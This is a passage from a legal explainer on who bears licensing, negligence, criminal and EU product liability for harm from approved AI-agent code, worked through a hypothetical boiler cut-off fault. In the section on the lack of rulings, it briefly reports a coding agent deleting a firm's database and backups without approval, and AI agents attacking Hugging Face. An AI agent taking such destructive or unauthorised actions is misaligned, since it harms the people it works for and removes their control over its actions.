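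A gas disaster in Massachusetts in 2018 weakened the case for one such exemption. A utility's plan for replacing a gas main did not account for the sensing lines that measured pressure in the old pipe. When workers disconnected that pipe, the equipment registered falling pressure and pushed more gas into the system. The resulting fires and explosions killed one person and damaged more than 100 buildings. No licensed engineer had sealed the plan, because state law did not require it. Massachusetts then ended the exemption for gas utility work, and federal accident investigators urged other states to do the same. A licensed engineer might also have missed the sensing lines, but would have had a professional duty to ask about them.

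### Canada's wider rule and the fight over a title

Canadian regulators claim much more software work as engineering. In a paper revised in 2023, Engineers Canada, the national organisation of the provincial and territorial regulators, says that to count as engineering, software work must require engineering principles and must concern the safeguarding of life, health, property, economic interests, public welfare or the environment. One sign that work meets the first condition is that the software controls engineered equipment. Work is likely to meet the second if a faulty or missing function would probably hurt someone.

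In most provinces, unlicensed developers may do such work only in a team where a qualified engineer takes responsibility for the overall system. The employer must arrange this, and a firm that practises engineering generally must also register with the regulator. In Quebec, however, people without a licence can do software engineering if they avoid the activities reserved for engineers and do not call themselves engineers. The paper is guidance, and each regulator applies the definition in its own province's law.

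The public dispute has been mostly about the job title. In July 2022 the regulators jointly declared that nobody could use "software engineer" without a licence. Alberta's regulator had asked a court to stop two companies, Jobber and iStock, from using the title, and Jobber's chief executive threatened to move the company's headquarters out of the province. Snyder (2024) reports in *Engineering regulators stand firm* that Alberta exempted the title from licensing in late 2023, and that a judge ruled for the companies days later. The regulator appealed.

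Ontario did not follow. In April 2024 the data company Secoda publicly complained about a letter from the province's regulator giving it 15 days to remove the title from its website. Technology companies argued that the term is commonly used around the world and that losing it makes hiring harder. The regulator replied that the title misleads people into thinking that the developer is licensed and accountable to it for the safety of the work. This argument has some force for software that can injure people, but much less for a website. For someone hurt by a boiler, whether a competent engineer supervised the work matters more than the developer's job title.

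### Aviation's designated engineers

Aviation has a closer equivalent to a required software sign-off. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) appoints private engineers as designated engineering representatives, who can approve technical data on its behalf within the limits of their appointment. Some are consultants, and others work for the manufacturer whose data they examine. The FAA can end an appointment at any time.

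A software designee does more than read an aircraft's code before approving it. The developers normally follow an industry standard called DO-178C, which lists 71 objectives for software whose failure could cause a catastrophe. For 30 of these, someone other than the developer must do the checking. The developers must trace each requirement to the code that carries it out and the tests that check it, and must test abnormal inputs as well as normal ones. The FAA's guidance divides the review into four stages, from the plans to the final certification. A dead sensor is an obvious abnormal input, so this process would probably have caught the boiler fault before anyone signed.

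The designee need not have designed the software. Aviation relies instead on independence and on evidence that accumulates during development, which suggests that a reviewer who did not direct the agent can still do a useful job. But the designee sees the work at several stages and has far more to examine than a pull request. The arrangement also has a weakness when the designee's employer wants the approval. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The flight-control software involved had acted on readings from a single sensor. Investigators criticised how the FAA had delegated certification work to Boeing, and Congress tightened the system in 2020.

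### New proposals to license software engineers

In *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, Sharma (2025) proposes licensing the engineers who build commercial AI products. They would have to complete standardised training, prove their competence and follow technical and ethical rules, and a professional tribunal could end their careers for malpractice. The licence would cover the developers of a coding agent, but it would not obviously cover a boiler company's employee who approves the agent's code.

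Bellack's October 2026 proposal is aimed at that employee. It would train and certify software engineers to write specifications that do not mislead agents and to review the results. Companies used to teach this judgment by giving beginners small repairs and then larger projects, but agents now do many of those small jobs, and a beginner with several agents can do far more damage than one who fixes bugs by hand. Bellack would copy the training of architects, who start with analysis and visual work, move gradually to the detailed plans under a licensed architect, and usually get a licence more than ten years after starting college.

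Steve McConnell, a writer on software development, compared software engineers to architects in 1999. Bellack (2026) says in *Explainer #10* that McConnell's licensing proposal deserved more attention than it got. Similarly, NSPE (2023) wants people who design or oversee AI systems that directly affect public safety to meet engineering licensure standards. In its advice to the US standards agency, NSPE also asked for a licensed or certified person with authority to approve or reject an AI project.

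Supporters of licensing mainly argue that a licence gives an employee a reason to refuse. Schrader, in *Don't Ban Infinite Scrolling, License Engineers Instead*, writes that engineers who could lose their licence can turn down unsafe designs. Sharma likewise expects professional rules to help engineers resist an employer who wants to release a product too early. An employer can quite easily replace one employee who refuses, but it gains less by doing so if every possible replacement has the same duty.

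Vlasceanu and Collins (2026), in *Structural Barriers to the Ethical Agency of Engineers*, give reasons to doubt that individual duties are enough. They interviewed AI and software engineers at startups, large technology companies, financial firms and universities. The engineers knew about possible harms but could rarely change the outcome, because managers rewarded speed, responsibility was split among many people, and companies turned ethical questions into checklists. Vlasceanu and Collins conclude that more ethics training will not fix this. A licence differs from training because a board can enforce it, so their findings do not refute Sharma or Schrader. But the findings do suggest that if employers keep the same deadlines, a licensed engineer could have to choose between signing and losing the job.

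The law professor Bryan Choi, as Sharma reports, is sceptical of a professional standard of care for AI engineers because the field is young and has not agreed on its methods. Sharma answers that a field comes to agree on its methods by becoming a profession. Choi's objection seems stronger for agent-written code, at least for now, because an examination written in 2026 could be out of date before the first candidates sat it. Bellack acknowledges that senior engineers are still working out how to direct agents as the tools improve, and that nobody has yet turned their practices into a body of knowledge.

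Licensing could also shut out small firms and independent developers, and protect existing engineers from competition. Schrader replies that the law requires civil engineers, but not carpenters, to be licensed, and could make a similar distinction in software. Limiting the rule to functions that can injure people, as in Canada, would answer much of the objection. Someone would still have to decide which functions those are, and companies would have a reason to describe theirs as harmless.

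None of these proposals is law, and some state politicians have been moving to weaken licensing instead. ASCE (2025), the civil engineers' society, reports that Florida legislators considered a plan to eliminate 70 state boards and commissions, and that Arizona took steps that could have weakened civil engineering licences. According to NSPE, a Florida licensing bill got no further than its first committee hearings. States that are debating whether to keep their engineering boards seem unlikely to ask those boards to supervise millions of software changes.

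### The boiler approver, without a licence and with one

The employee who approved the boiler cut-off has no engineering licence. In California, the industrial exemption would probably cover the work because the company was designing its own product. The state's engineering board would then have no licence to suspend and no unlawful practice to punish. German state laws protect the title "Ingenieur" but do not generally require a licensed engineer to approve a product's software, so the employee is unlikely to face professional discipline there either.

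If the company worked in Ontario instead, the regulator could ask it, even before the accident, which licensed engineer had taken responsibility for the system. Under Engineers Canada's criteria, a licensed engineer should have done so, because the software controls a burner and a missing function in it can scald someone.

Now suppose the approver does hold a North Carolina licence, and the company's rules require their seal on the design document for each release. The engineer first sees the 1,200 lines when the agent has finished, spends the same eleven minutes on them and seals the document. This closely resembles Case 24-02, in which a cursory review of plans missed a safety feature. It also appears to break the state's binding rule, because the engineer had no part in the work while it was under way. A board could find that the engineer broke the rule even if no sensor had ever failed.

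The result could change if the engineer had directed the agent. Suppose the engineer had written a specification requiring the code to shut the burner down when a reading was missing, approved the agent's plan and reviewed the code, but overlooked that the agent had left out the shutdown. The engineer would have a good claim to have been in responsible charge. The board would then have to decide whether the engineer had checked the code carefully enough, since even close supervision can be done badly. If the specification never mentioned a failed sensor, the board would probably question the engineer's competence in burner controls.

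The duty is less clear for a licensed engineer who only clicked "approve" and sealed nothing. Their lawyer would argue that the company's work was exempt and that the rule on seals did not apply. The licensing board might answer that a licensee must exercise responsible charge over all their professional work. It is uncertain which argument would win, and a company could avoid the question by never asking for a seal.

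A board that found a violation could order the engineer to take a course on control systems, bar them from safety software or suspend their licence. It generally could not discipline an unlicensed manager who had let one person approve a safety function alone. Newfoundland and Labrador's system also covers firms, which hold their own permits and must set internal policies on AI tools and workflows, so a regulator there could ask the company as well as the engineer why eleven minutes had been enough.

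## Negligence claims and criminal charges over a careless approval

The scalded tenant can sue whether or not anyone at the boiler company holds an engineering licence. In California, the tenant can sue the company for selling a defective product without proving that anyone was careless. A negligence claim is harder to win, but the tenant can also bring one against people who sold nothing, such as the employee who approved the code.

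### The four elements of negligence

A claimant in a US negligence case must prove duty, breach, causation and damage. Staff of the California Legislature applied these elements to AI in an analysis of a 2025 bill, writing that developers or users are liable if their oversight of a system falls below a reasonable standard and this causes an injury.

A duty of care is rarely in doubt when a product physically injures someone. In *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), a car's wooden wheel collapsed and injured the owner. Buick had bought the wheel from another manufacturer, and the owner had bought the car from a dealer, so he had no contract with Buick. New York's highest court still held Buick responsible because a reasonable inspection could have revealed the weak wood. A company that ships an agent's code is in much the same position as Buick was with the wheel.

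The employee probably owes the tenant a duty too. People who carelessly injure a stranger while doing their job are generally personally liable, even though their employer is liable as well. The employee could argue that they only checked someone else's work and owed that check to the company, not the tenant. Courts are less willing to impose a duty on a person who fails to prevent harm than on one who causes it. But the code could not go out without the approval, so a court might well treat the approval as an act that caused the harm rather than a failure to prevent it.

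The jury decides whether there was a breach by asking what a reasonably careful person would have done in the same position. Common practice in the industry is evidence of this, but not conclusive. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their coal barges in a storm that their crews would have heard about with working radios. Most tug owners did not supply radios, but the appeals court still found the owners liable. Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry may be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. A software company therefore has only a partial defence if its competitors approve agents' code just as quickly.

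No federal standard defines careful use of AI. The litigator Och (2026), in *Negligence & AI*, expects courts to build a standard from industry practice, voluntary frameworks, expert testimony and companies' own policies. She also expects the standard to vary by state.

Causation has two parts. The injury must not have been going to happen without the carelessness, and a careful person must have been able to foresee that kind of injury. According to Och, courts tend to ask whether the defendant should have anticipated the general type of risk, and the exact outcome matters less. Temperature sensors fail often enough that the boiler company would struggle to call a missing reading unforeseeable. The tenant would find it harder to prove that the carelessness led to the injury, because the jury must be persuaded that a careful reviewer would probably have noticed the missing check.

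Finally, the tenant must prove damage, such as medical bills, lost earnings and pain.

### Why courts do not treat programmers as professionals

Programmers are professionals in everyday speech, but the word has a narrower meaning in US negligence law, and that meaning affects what a jury may decide. The law professor Bryan Choi explains the difference in *Software Professionals, Malpractice Law, and Codes of Ethics*, a 2021 essay in Communications of the ACM. If a home inspector misses a serious defect, the jury can find the inspector careless even if they followed the industry's standard checklist, because the checklist itself may be inadequate. In a malpractice claim against a doctor, the jury must apply the customs of the medical profession and cannot substitute its own opinion if other doctors accept what the doctor did.

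Courts have mostly refused to treat programmers as professionals who can be liable for malpractice, as doctors can. The leading case is *Hospital Computer Systems v. Staten Island Hospital* (1992), in which a federal court in New Jersey applied New York law. The hospital was unhappy with the company's financial software, and its claims included one for "computer malpractice", which the court dismissed. The court quoted an earlier New York decision that "a profession is not a business" and that a profession requires long formal training, a licence, a demanding code of ethics and a system of discipline. Computer consultants had not met those requirements, so clients had no reason to trust them as they would a doctor.

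The hospital had found only one decision in its favour, a 1986 ruling in which an Indiana appeals court compared a business that hires a custom programmer to a patient who consults a doctor. Kaner (1996) counted between one and five successful computer malpractice suits in the whole country, depending on the definition. Tobey writes in *Software Malpractice in the Age of AI* that US courts have "almost universally rejected" the malpractice theory. Choi goes further, writing that every court to consider the question has refused to recognise software developers as professionals, but the Indiana decision is an exception.

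Programmers can still be held liable. The New Jersey court said that people outside the professions have duties under contracts and ordinary negligence law. The hospital lost its ordinary negligence claim only because it conceded that New York law did not support the claim, and it kept part of its claim for breach of contract.

Choi thinks the courts are using the wrong test for what counts as a profession. Their list of professional traits goes back to early twentieth-century sociologists who wanted to separate "gentlemanly" occupations from common ones. He would ask whether bad outcomes are inevitable in the work, whether they come from real uncertainty in the field, and whether society needs the work done anyway. Medicine meets this test, but electrical work does not, because electricians largely agree on how to avoid starting a fire. Choi argues that software also meets it, since complex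 programs contain undetected faults however carefully people design and test them, and any fault looks like carelessness once somebody has found it.

Sharma cites Choi's doubts about a professional standard for AI engineers in arguing for licences. Those doubts concern the people who build AI models. In *AI Malpractice* (2024), Choi suggests strict liability for their work in the short term, partly because society does not yet depend on it. He accepts that malpractice or ordinary negligence may suit it better later.

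Choi's argument for a malpractice standard probably would not protect the boiler approver, even though approving an agent's code is software work. Experts disagree about how to structure a large program, but hardly anyone who designs burner controls would leave the burner on when the temperature is unknown. On that point the approver is more like an electrician than a doctor. A malpractice standard would help more in judging how long to spend on a review, where practice varies and jurors have little experience of their own.

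### When the only loss is money

Faulty software often costs people money without injuring anyone or damaging their property. US courts generally do not allow negligence claims for such losses, under the economic loss rule. If the two sides have a contract, the rule holds them to the bargain they made. Between strangers, it prevents one mistake from leading to an unlimited number of claims. In 2019 the California Supreme Court applied the rule to businesses near the Aliso Canyon gas leak. The businesses had lost customers when thousands of residents moved away for months, but they could not recover those losses in negligence because the leak had not injured their owners or damaged their property.

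The largest recent software dispute of this kind followed a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike in July 2024, which crashed more than 8 million Windows computers. Delta Air Lines cancelled 7,000 flights and put its net loss at about $500 million. In May 2025 a Georgia judge let part of Delta's lawsuit go ahead. *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (Stempel, 2025) presents the ruling as a success for Delta, while *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta's $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* (Transportation Today, 2025) presents it as a defeat.

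Both accounts have some merit. Delta's general arguments against the economic loss rule did not persuade the judge, who noted that two sophisticated companies could have written their contract to avoid the rule. But she allowed claims to proceed for computer trespass and for gross negligence, which means an extreme departure from ordinary care. Delta had alleged that CrowdStrike would have found the error by testing the update on a single computer. The judge did not decide whether this was true. Courts at that stage of a case read a claimant's allegations by "indulgent standards", she wrote in a passage quoted in AirlineGeeks' *Judge Says Delta Can Sue Company Linked to 2024 Computer Outage*. CrowdStrike's lawyer expects the contract to limit any damages to less than $10 million even if Delta wins.

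The rule does not bar claims by the tenant who was burned or the owner whose flat was damaged. It could bar a claim by a landlord in another city who reads about the accident and pays to replace a dozen controllers that have not yet failed. That landlord has lost only money and would normally have to rely on a contract or a warranty.

### What the approval adds to the claim

The approval proves that an employee had the code on screen and could have stopped the fault by rejecting it. It also gives the tenant a particular person to sue. If the company had merged the change automatically, the tenant could still blame the company for having no review but would find it harder to identify one careless individual.

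The company can use the same record to show the jury that it required a human check and that the check took place. The employee's lawyer would want to show how little the company required, and would ask who set the deadlines and who decided that one reviewer was enough. The interests of the company and the employee may conflict so sharply that each needs a separate lawyer.

How much the approval helps the company depends on what other records it kept. Och lists version histories, audit trails and records of human review among the documents that can decide a dispute about causation. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026), summarizing an article by its lawyers, similarly advises that companies may need to document how they use AI coding tools to show reasonable security after a data breach. *Vibe coding, Real liability*, an article from the law firm McDonald Hopkins, notes that a company must protect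 the personal data it collects no matter who or what wrote the application.

Written policies can also hurt the company that wrote them. Och warns that claimants may treat a statement of good intentions as a standard the company set for itself and failed to meet. If the boiler company's website promises that experts examine every safety function in depth, the tenant's lawyer will read that promise to the jury and contrast it with the eleven-minute approval. Och advises companies to write policies that their staff can follow, and to follow them.

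Improving the process after an accident carries less risk, because US rules of evidence generally prevent a claimant from using later safety improvements, such as longer reviews, to prove earlier negligence.

The maker of the coding agent might also cite the approval, arguing that a human decision to release the code broke the chain of causation between its product and the injury. Och expects some courts to accept such arguments and others to hold that overreliance on AI is foreseeable.

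### The Hand formula

Eleven minutes sounds short, but a jury still needs some way to decide how long would have been enough. Learned Hand offered one in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge had broken loose in New York harbour and sunk while its attendant was ashore. Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the burden of a precaution (B), the probability of an accident (P) and the size of the loss (L). Leaving out the precaution is careless if

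B < P × L

When a precaution reduces a risk without removing it, P is the reduction in the chance of injury. Suppose two more hours of review would cost $300, at $150 an hour, and the injury would cost $2 million. If the extra review cuts the chance of injury by 0.1 percentage point, it avoids an expected loss of $2,000, and skipping it is careless. If it cuts the chance by only 0.01 point, it avoids an expected loss of $200, and skipping it is reasonable.

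| Precaution | Cost | Cut in the chance of injury | Expected loss avoided | Careless to omit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two more hours of review | $300 | 0.1 percentage point | $2,000 | Yes |
| Two more hours of review | $300 | 0.01 percentage point | $200 | No |
| A ten-minute test with a dead sensor | $25 | 0.01 percentage point | $200 | Yes |

The probability has to cover every boiler that receives the update. If the company has 20,000 controllers in use and the extra review lowers the risk at each by one in 20 million, it lowers the total risk by about 0.1 percentage point. A risk that looks negligible in one home can therefore justify a lot of checking when one approval affects thousands of homes.

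But nobody knows P. In this example the extra review breaks even at 0.015 percentage point, or about one injury in 6,700 such releases. Even with good measurements of how many faults reviewers catch, nobody could estimate the risk of one particular change that precisely. After an accident, jurors may also overestimate how likely it had been.

The cost of review is uncertain too. Two extra hours on each of 2,000 changes a year would cost $600,000 and might delay urgent repairs. A company could reasonably save long reviews for code that can injure someone, but that would not help it here, because a burner's cut-off is an obvious candidate for long review.

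Juries seldom do this arithmetic. Under California's standard instruction, jurors consider what a reasonably careful person would have done in the same situation. The American Law Institute's current summary of negligence law lists the likelihood of harm, its severity and the burden of precautions as the main factors, but doesn't require numerical values for them. There is also a moral objection to the formula, since the company saves the $300 while the tenant bears the risk.

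The tenant's claim can also fail even if the omitted precaution passes Hand's test. Suppose the chance of injury was 0.4% without the extra review and would have been 0.3% with it. The review was worth $2,000, so leaving it out was careless. But it would have prevented only one in four such injuries, and the tenant normally has to show that it would more likely than not have prevented this one. A claim based only on the short review could therefore fail.

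A claim based on the missing test is stronger, because if the company had run the code once with a disconnected sensor, it would almost certainly have seen the burner stay on. Delta's argument about testing on one computer has the same advantage.

### California's ban on blaming the AI

In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay about 812 Canadian dollars. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) cites the airline's argument as an example of a defence that the state should rule out, although it found no case in which such a defence had succeeded.

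The resulting law, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), took effect on 1 January 2026. Defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, had worried that an early version of AB 316 would exclude any evidence about how an AI system behaved. The California Legislature amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify which defences remained. Under the final text, a defendant can still present evidence about causation, whether the harm was foreseeable, and the fault of other people or companies. The claimant must still prove every element of negligence. The law firm Baker Botts points out that AB 316 does not create strict liability, and that it covers everyone from the developer of a model to the business that uses it.

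The boiler company could not defend itself in a California court by arguing that the agent left out the check on its own initiative. It could argue that the sensor's manufacturer was partly to blame, or that the tenant had ignored a warning light. A claim that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would write is harder to judge. The law allows arguments about foreseeability, but this one comes close to the forbidden argument that the agent acted on its own. A sensible court would ask whether a careful company would have expected this type of fault, whoever wrote the code, and the boiler company would probably lose on that question.

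It is less clear whether the employee "used" AI if a colleague instructed the agent and the employee only read the result. The answer matters little, because the employee's approval was a human act and blaming the agent would not explain why they accepted its work.

AB 316 probably changes few outcomes, since courts were already unlikely to accept the defence. The law may mainly save claimants the cost of arguing against it.

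### No ruling yet on agent-written code

No court appears to have decided in 2026 who is liable for harm caused by agent-written code, or to have applied AB 316. Wilk Auslander's *AI and the Law*, an article by a New York litigator, describes the case law on harm from AI as sparse. It opens with PocketOS, a small software firm. In April 2026, the firm's coding agent deleted its main database and backups in nine seconds, but the firm recovered its data because the cloud provider had other copies. Nobody had approved the deletion, so the incident is a poor guide to cases about code an engineer approved.

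Other lawsuits give some idea of how courts might reason. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in the design of their platforms and awarded $6 million, half as punishment, according to Stanford Law School's *Architectural Negligence*. The verdict shows jurors will apply ordinary negligence to software design. But the case concerned features the companies had chosen on purpose, whereas the boiler fault was an oversight.

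California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026, may produce a ruling on what companies should expect from their agents. It follows an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state's attorney general says the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because of poor security practices. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026) describes the suit as a public nuisance case, so it may not settle much about negligence. The case also concerns what agents did while running, without an engineer approving finished code first.

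That difference matters to a dispute among lawyers over whether negligence law can deal with AI agents. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, questions whether negligence is an adequate framework if even reasonable care cannot remove the risk of harm from agents. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, argues that existing law needs only limited changes, and that courts have dealt with similar problems of causation in medical cases. Herbosch's view fits approved code well, whatever the answer for agents at work. Once the agent has finished, the boiler's cut-off is an ordinary program. An expert can read it, run it with a failed sensor and show a jury what happens, without knowing why the agent wrote it that way.

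### What prosecutors would have to prove

A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, and most serious offences also require a particular state of mind. The definitions vary between countries and US states.

| State of mind | Example of an offence | An approver at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Intent or knowledge | Fraud, or knowingly making a false statement to a federal agency | Someone who knows that the software cheats a safety test and helps to hide it |
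| Recklessness, meaning that the person knew of a serious risk and ignored it | Manslaughter in many US states | Someone who knew that a dead sensor left the burner on, if a person died |
| Criminal or gross negligence, meaning an extreme failure to notice or avoid a serious risk | Involuntary manslaughter in California | Someone who released a safety function without looking at it, if a person died |
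| Ordinary negligence | Negligent bodily injury in Germany | Someone whose careless check led to an injury |

A few US offences require no guilty state of mind. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats in a food warehouse, because he had the authority to prevent the violation. The rule comes from food and drug law, so it could matter for software in medical devices. It targets people with power over the company's operations, and an ordinary code reviewer rarely has that power.

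Engineers have approved fatal designs without going to prison. In 1981, two walkways collapsed in the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, killing 114 people. The steel fabricator had proposed rearranging the rods that held up the walkways, a change that doubled the load on one connection. The engineers approved it without calculating its effect. Two of them lost their Missouri licences, but no one was convicted of a crime. This case is perhaps the closest of the well-known engineering failures to approving an agent's change after a quick look.

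Prosecutors can charge the person supervising an automated system even when they don't charge the company. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while driving itself, and investigators found that the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been streaming a television show. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber but charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation. The case is no precedent for a hurried code review, because her job was to watch the road continuously and somebody died.

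Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports a bipartisan push by some US senators in autumn 2026 to make both makers and users of advanced AI models civilly and criminally liable for misuse of the systems. The proposal would not obviously cover an honest mistake in a review.

### How James Liang's case differs

In *Who is liable for code written by LLMs?*, a post from March 2026, Seemann warns readers that they could go to prison if their agents' software goes badly enough wrong. Seemann's example is James Liang, an engineer who went to prison over the Volkswagen emissions scandal.

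Liang helped develop a diesel engine for the US market. According to his guilty plea, he and his colleagues realised it could not meet US pollution limits and still appeal to customers. They designed software that recognised an official emissions test and turned up the pollution controls during the test. On the road, the cars emitted far more. Liang attended meetings where colleagues told US regulators that the cars complied, and he knew they did not.

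In 2016 he pleaded guilty to conspiring to defraud the United States, commit wire fraud and violate the Clean Air Act. In 2017 a federal judge sentenced him to 40 months in prison and a $200,000 fine, more than prosecutors had requested. His lawyer had stressed that he was not the mastermind. The sentence supports Seemann's point that being low in the hierarchy does not protect an engineer.

Liang's case does not support the wider warning about agents, because his crime was agreeing to deceive, and the boiler approver made no such agreement. Prosecutors could not have convicted Liang of this conspiracy if he had merely approved a supplier's code without reading it or knowing that it cheated.

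Not reading the code does not fully protect an engineer, however, because US courts can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case that drew on criminal law, the Supreme Court held that this requires a person to believe that a fact very probably exists and to take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. Skipping the code because of a deadline meets neither condition, but an engineer may meet them by suspecting that an agent has disabled a safety check and approving the change unread in order to deny knowing about it.

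### The boiler case in court

In California, the tenant's negligence claim against the company looks strong. The company owed a duty to people who live with its product, could have foreseen a dead sensor, and could have exposed the fault with a simple test. The tenant's lawyer would probably lead with the missing test and use the eleven minutes to show a general lack of care. The company would point to its human approval and passing tests, but neither addressed the danger that injured the tenant.

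The claim against the employee is weaker because the 1,200 lines contained nothing visibly wrong, and the tenant would have to show that a careful reviewer would probably have noticed the omission. A jury could expect a specialist in burner controls to ask about failed sensors, but might excuse a web developer whose manager had told them to clear a backlog, and blame the manager instead. If the employee was careless in doing their job, the company would also be liable for that carelessness.

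A California prosecutor would have little basis for criminal charges. The tenant survived, which rules out manslaughter, and the state has no general offence of negligently injuring someone. Even if the tenant had died, a quick review of code that had passed all its tests would be hard to call an extreme departure from ordinary care.

The employee faces more legal risk if the flat is in Germany, where negligently causing bodily injury is a crime punishable by up to three years in prison. Prosecutors could also investigate the managers, but they could not charge the company, because German criminal law applies only to individuals. Prosecutors would need to show that proper care by the suspect would have prevented the injury. Any reasonable doubt about whether a longer review would have found the fault would favour the employee. Prosecutors can also drop minor cases, sometimes in return for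 a payment, and that seems more likely than prison.

Suppose the agent had written in the pull request description that the new cut-off did not handle missing readings, and the employee had read this and approved the change anyway. The tenant would no longer have to prove that a careful reviewer would have discovered the fault. If somebody had died, prosecutors could argue that the employee knew of the risk and ignored it. An employee who had not opened the description would have a better defence to a charge of recklessness, but hardly a better one to the tenant's claim.

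Criminal liability can also depend on what people know after an accident. US law requires companies to report dangerous defects in consumer products to a federal safety agency, and knowingly and wilfully failing to do so is a crime. In 2023 a jury convicted two executives of failing to report that dehumidifiers their companies sold could catch fire. If the boiler company's managers learned that its update had caused the burns, but left the code running in other homes and told nobody, they would be much more likely to be prosecuted than the employee who approved it.

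## Strict liability for defective software in the EU

If the boiler in the hypothetical case is in Germany, the tenant can claim compensation from the company without proving that anyone was careless. The EU has had strict liability for products since 1985, but lawyers long disagreed about whether it covered software. Directive 2024/2853 establishes that it does, and EU countries must write the directive into their own law by 9 December 2026.

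The directive *Liability for defective products* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2024) classes software, including AI systems, as a product whether it runs inside a device, on the customer's computer or in the cloud. The lawmakers treated source code on its own as information, like the contents of an e-book, so it is not a product, although the program that runs on a boiler controller is.

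The new rules apply to products that reach the EU market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, a summary of the act. The boiler company starts selling in January 2027, so the new rules cover all its controllers. A controller sold in 2025 would normally stay under the old rules, even if the faulty update arrived in 2027, unless the update substantially modified the product. Where product safety law has no test of its own, an update counts as a substantial modification if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee, and also changes the hazard or raises the risk. The lawmakers regarded a product modified in this way as essentially new.

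### What the claimant must prove

The claimant has to prove damage, a defect in the product, and a causal link between the two. The directive compensates individuals, whether or not they bought the product, but it does not compensate companies for their own losses. Claimants have three years to sue from the day they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who is liable. The right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years if the injury was slow to appear.

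The directive covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of private data. The table applies these rules to a version of the boiler case in which the water also ruined the tenant's laptop.

| Loss | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| The tenant's medical bills and lost wages | Yes |
| The tenant's pain and suffering | Yes, as far as national law allows, and German law does |
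| The laptop | Yes, unless the tenant used it only for work |
| Private photos on the laptop | Yes, unless the tenant can restore them at no cost |
| Client files on the laptop | No |
| Water damage to the flat | Not if a company owns it. A private landlord can probably claim, but a court might have to decide whether a rented flat is property used only for professional purposes |
| The controller | No |
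| The boiler | Not if the boiler's maker fitted the controller or agreed to its use. If an installer added it without the maker's involvement, probably yes |
| The cost to another landlord of replacing controllers that have not failed | No |

Strict liability covers lost wages that result from an injury. It does not cover financial loss that involves no injury, property damage or loss of private data, nor does it cover a privacy breach or discrimination by itself. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) applies this to companies that sell AI agents under their own brand. They must pay if the agent injures someone, but not if it only loses the customer's money. JPMorgan leaves the client to bear losses from the bank's own agent. A victim of purely financial loss has to rely on a contract or another area of law.

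The new rules remove two limits on compensation for the damage they cover. Until now, claimants have had to bear the first 500 euros of property damage themselves, as Januschewsky explains in *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). Germany also capped the total a manufacturer had to pay for personal injuries.

### When software is defective

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court considers what the public at large may expect, not what this tenant expected or how hard the company tried.

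The court must consider all the circumstances, including the product's design and instructions, its intended users, and how they will foreseeably use it. Foreseeable use includes some misuse, for example by children or people who are not concentrating. With a connected product, the court also considers how other devices might affect it and whether it can learn new behaviour after the sale. A breach of cybersecurity duties, such as those in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, can help prove a defect.

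If a product's whole purpose is to prevent damage, the court must consider whether it failed to do so. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union give a smoke alarm as an example, and a boiler's over-temperature cut-off does a similar job. The company could not make an unsafe cut-off safe by warning customers in the manual that sensors sometimes fail.

Releasing a better version does not prove that the old one was defective. A recall is riskier for the company because a court can take it into account, although it does not create a presumption of a defect.

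### Disclosure of review logs

The tenant has no access to the company's repository, but once they have presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, they can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be limited to what is necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets, for instance by restricting who attends a hearing. The court can also require the company to present technical evidence in an understandable form. The company may also have to compile new documents from its existing records.

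For agent-written code, this evidence could include the pull request, the test results, the deployment log and the record of the agent's session, though the directive does not mention review logs. The company could reasonably object that the length of the review, eleven minutes, is irrelevant because the tenant does not have to prove carelessness. That objection is much weaker for the agent's description of the change and any review comments, which may show what the cut-off does when a reading is missing. The deployment log is also relevant because it shows which version the tenant's controller was running.

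If a company refuses to disclose relevant evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective. In Germany's version, the federal government's bill *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), this presumption applies when a defendant disobeys a court's disclosure order.

The bill's cost estimate assumes about 10,000 product liability cases a year in Germany, with a disclosure request in one out of ten, and 40 minutes of work for the company per request. Forty minutes seems far too little for software. An employee could export a pull request in that time, but finding an agent's session log, removing trade secrets and explaining the rest to a judge would take much longer.

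The duty to disclose covers only evidence that the defendant has. If the only record of the agent's session was on a laptop that the company has since wiped, there may be nothing to disclose, and national law decides whether the company faces a penalty for destroying the record. This might tempt companies to keep fewer logs, although a company with few records would also find it harder to show that the accident had another cause.

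### Presumptions that make proof easier

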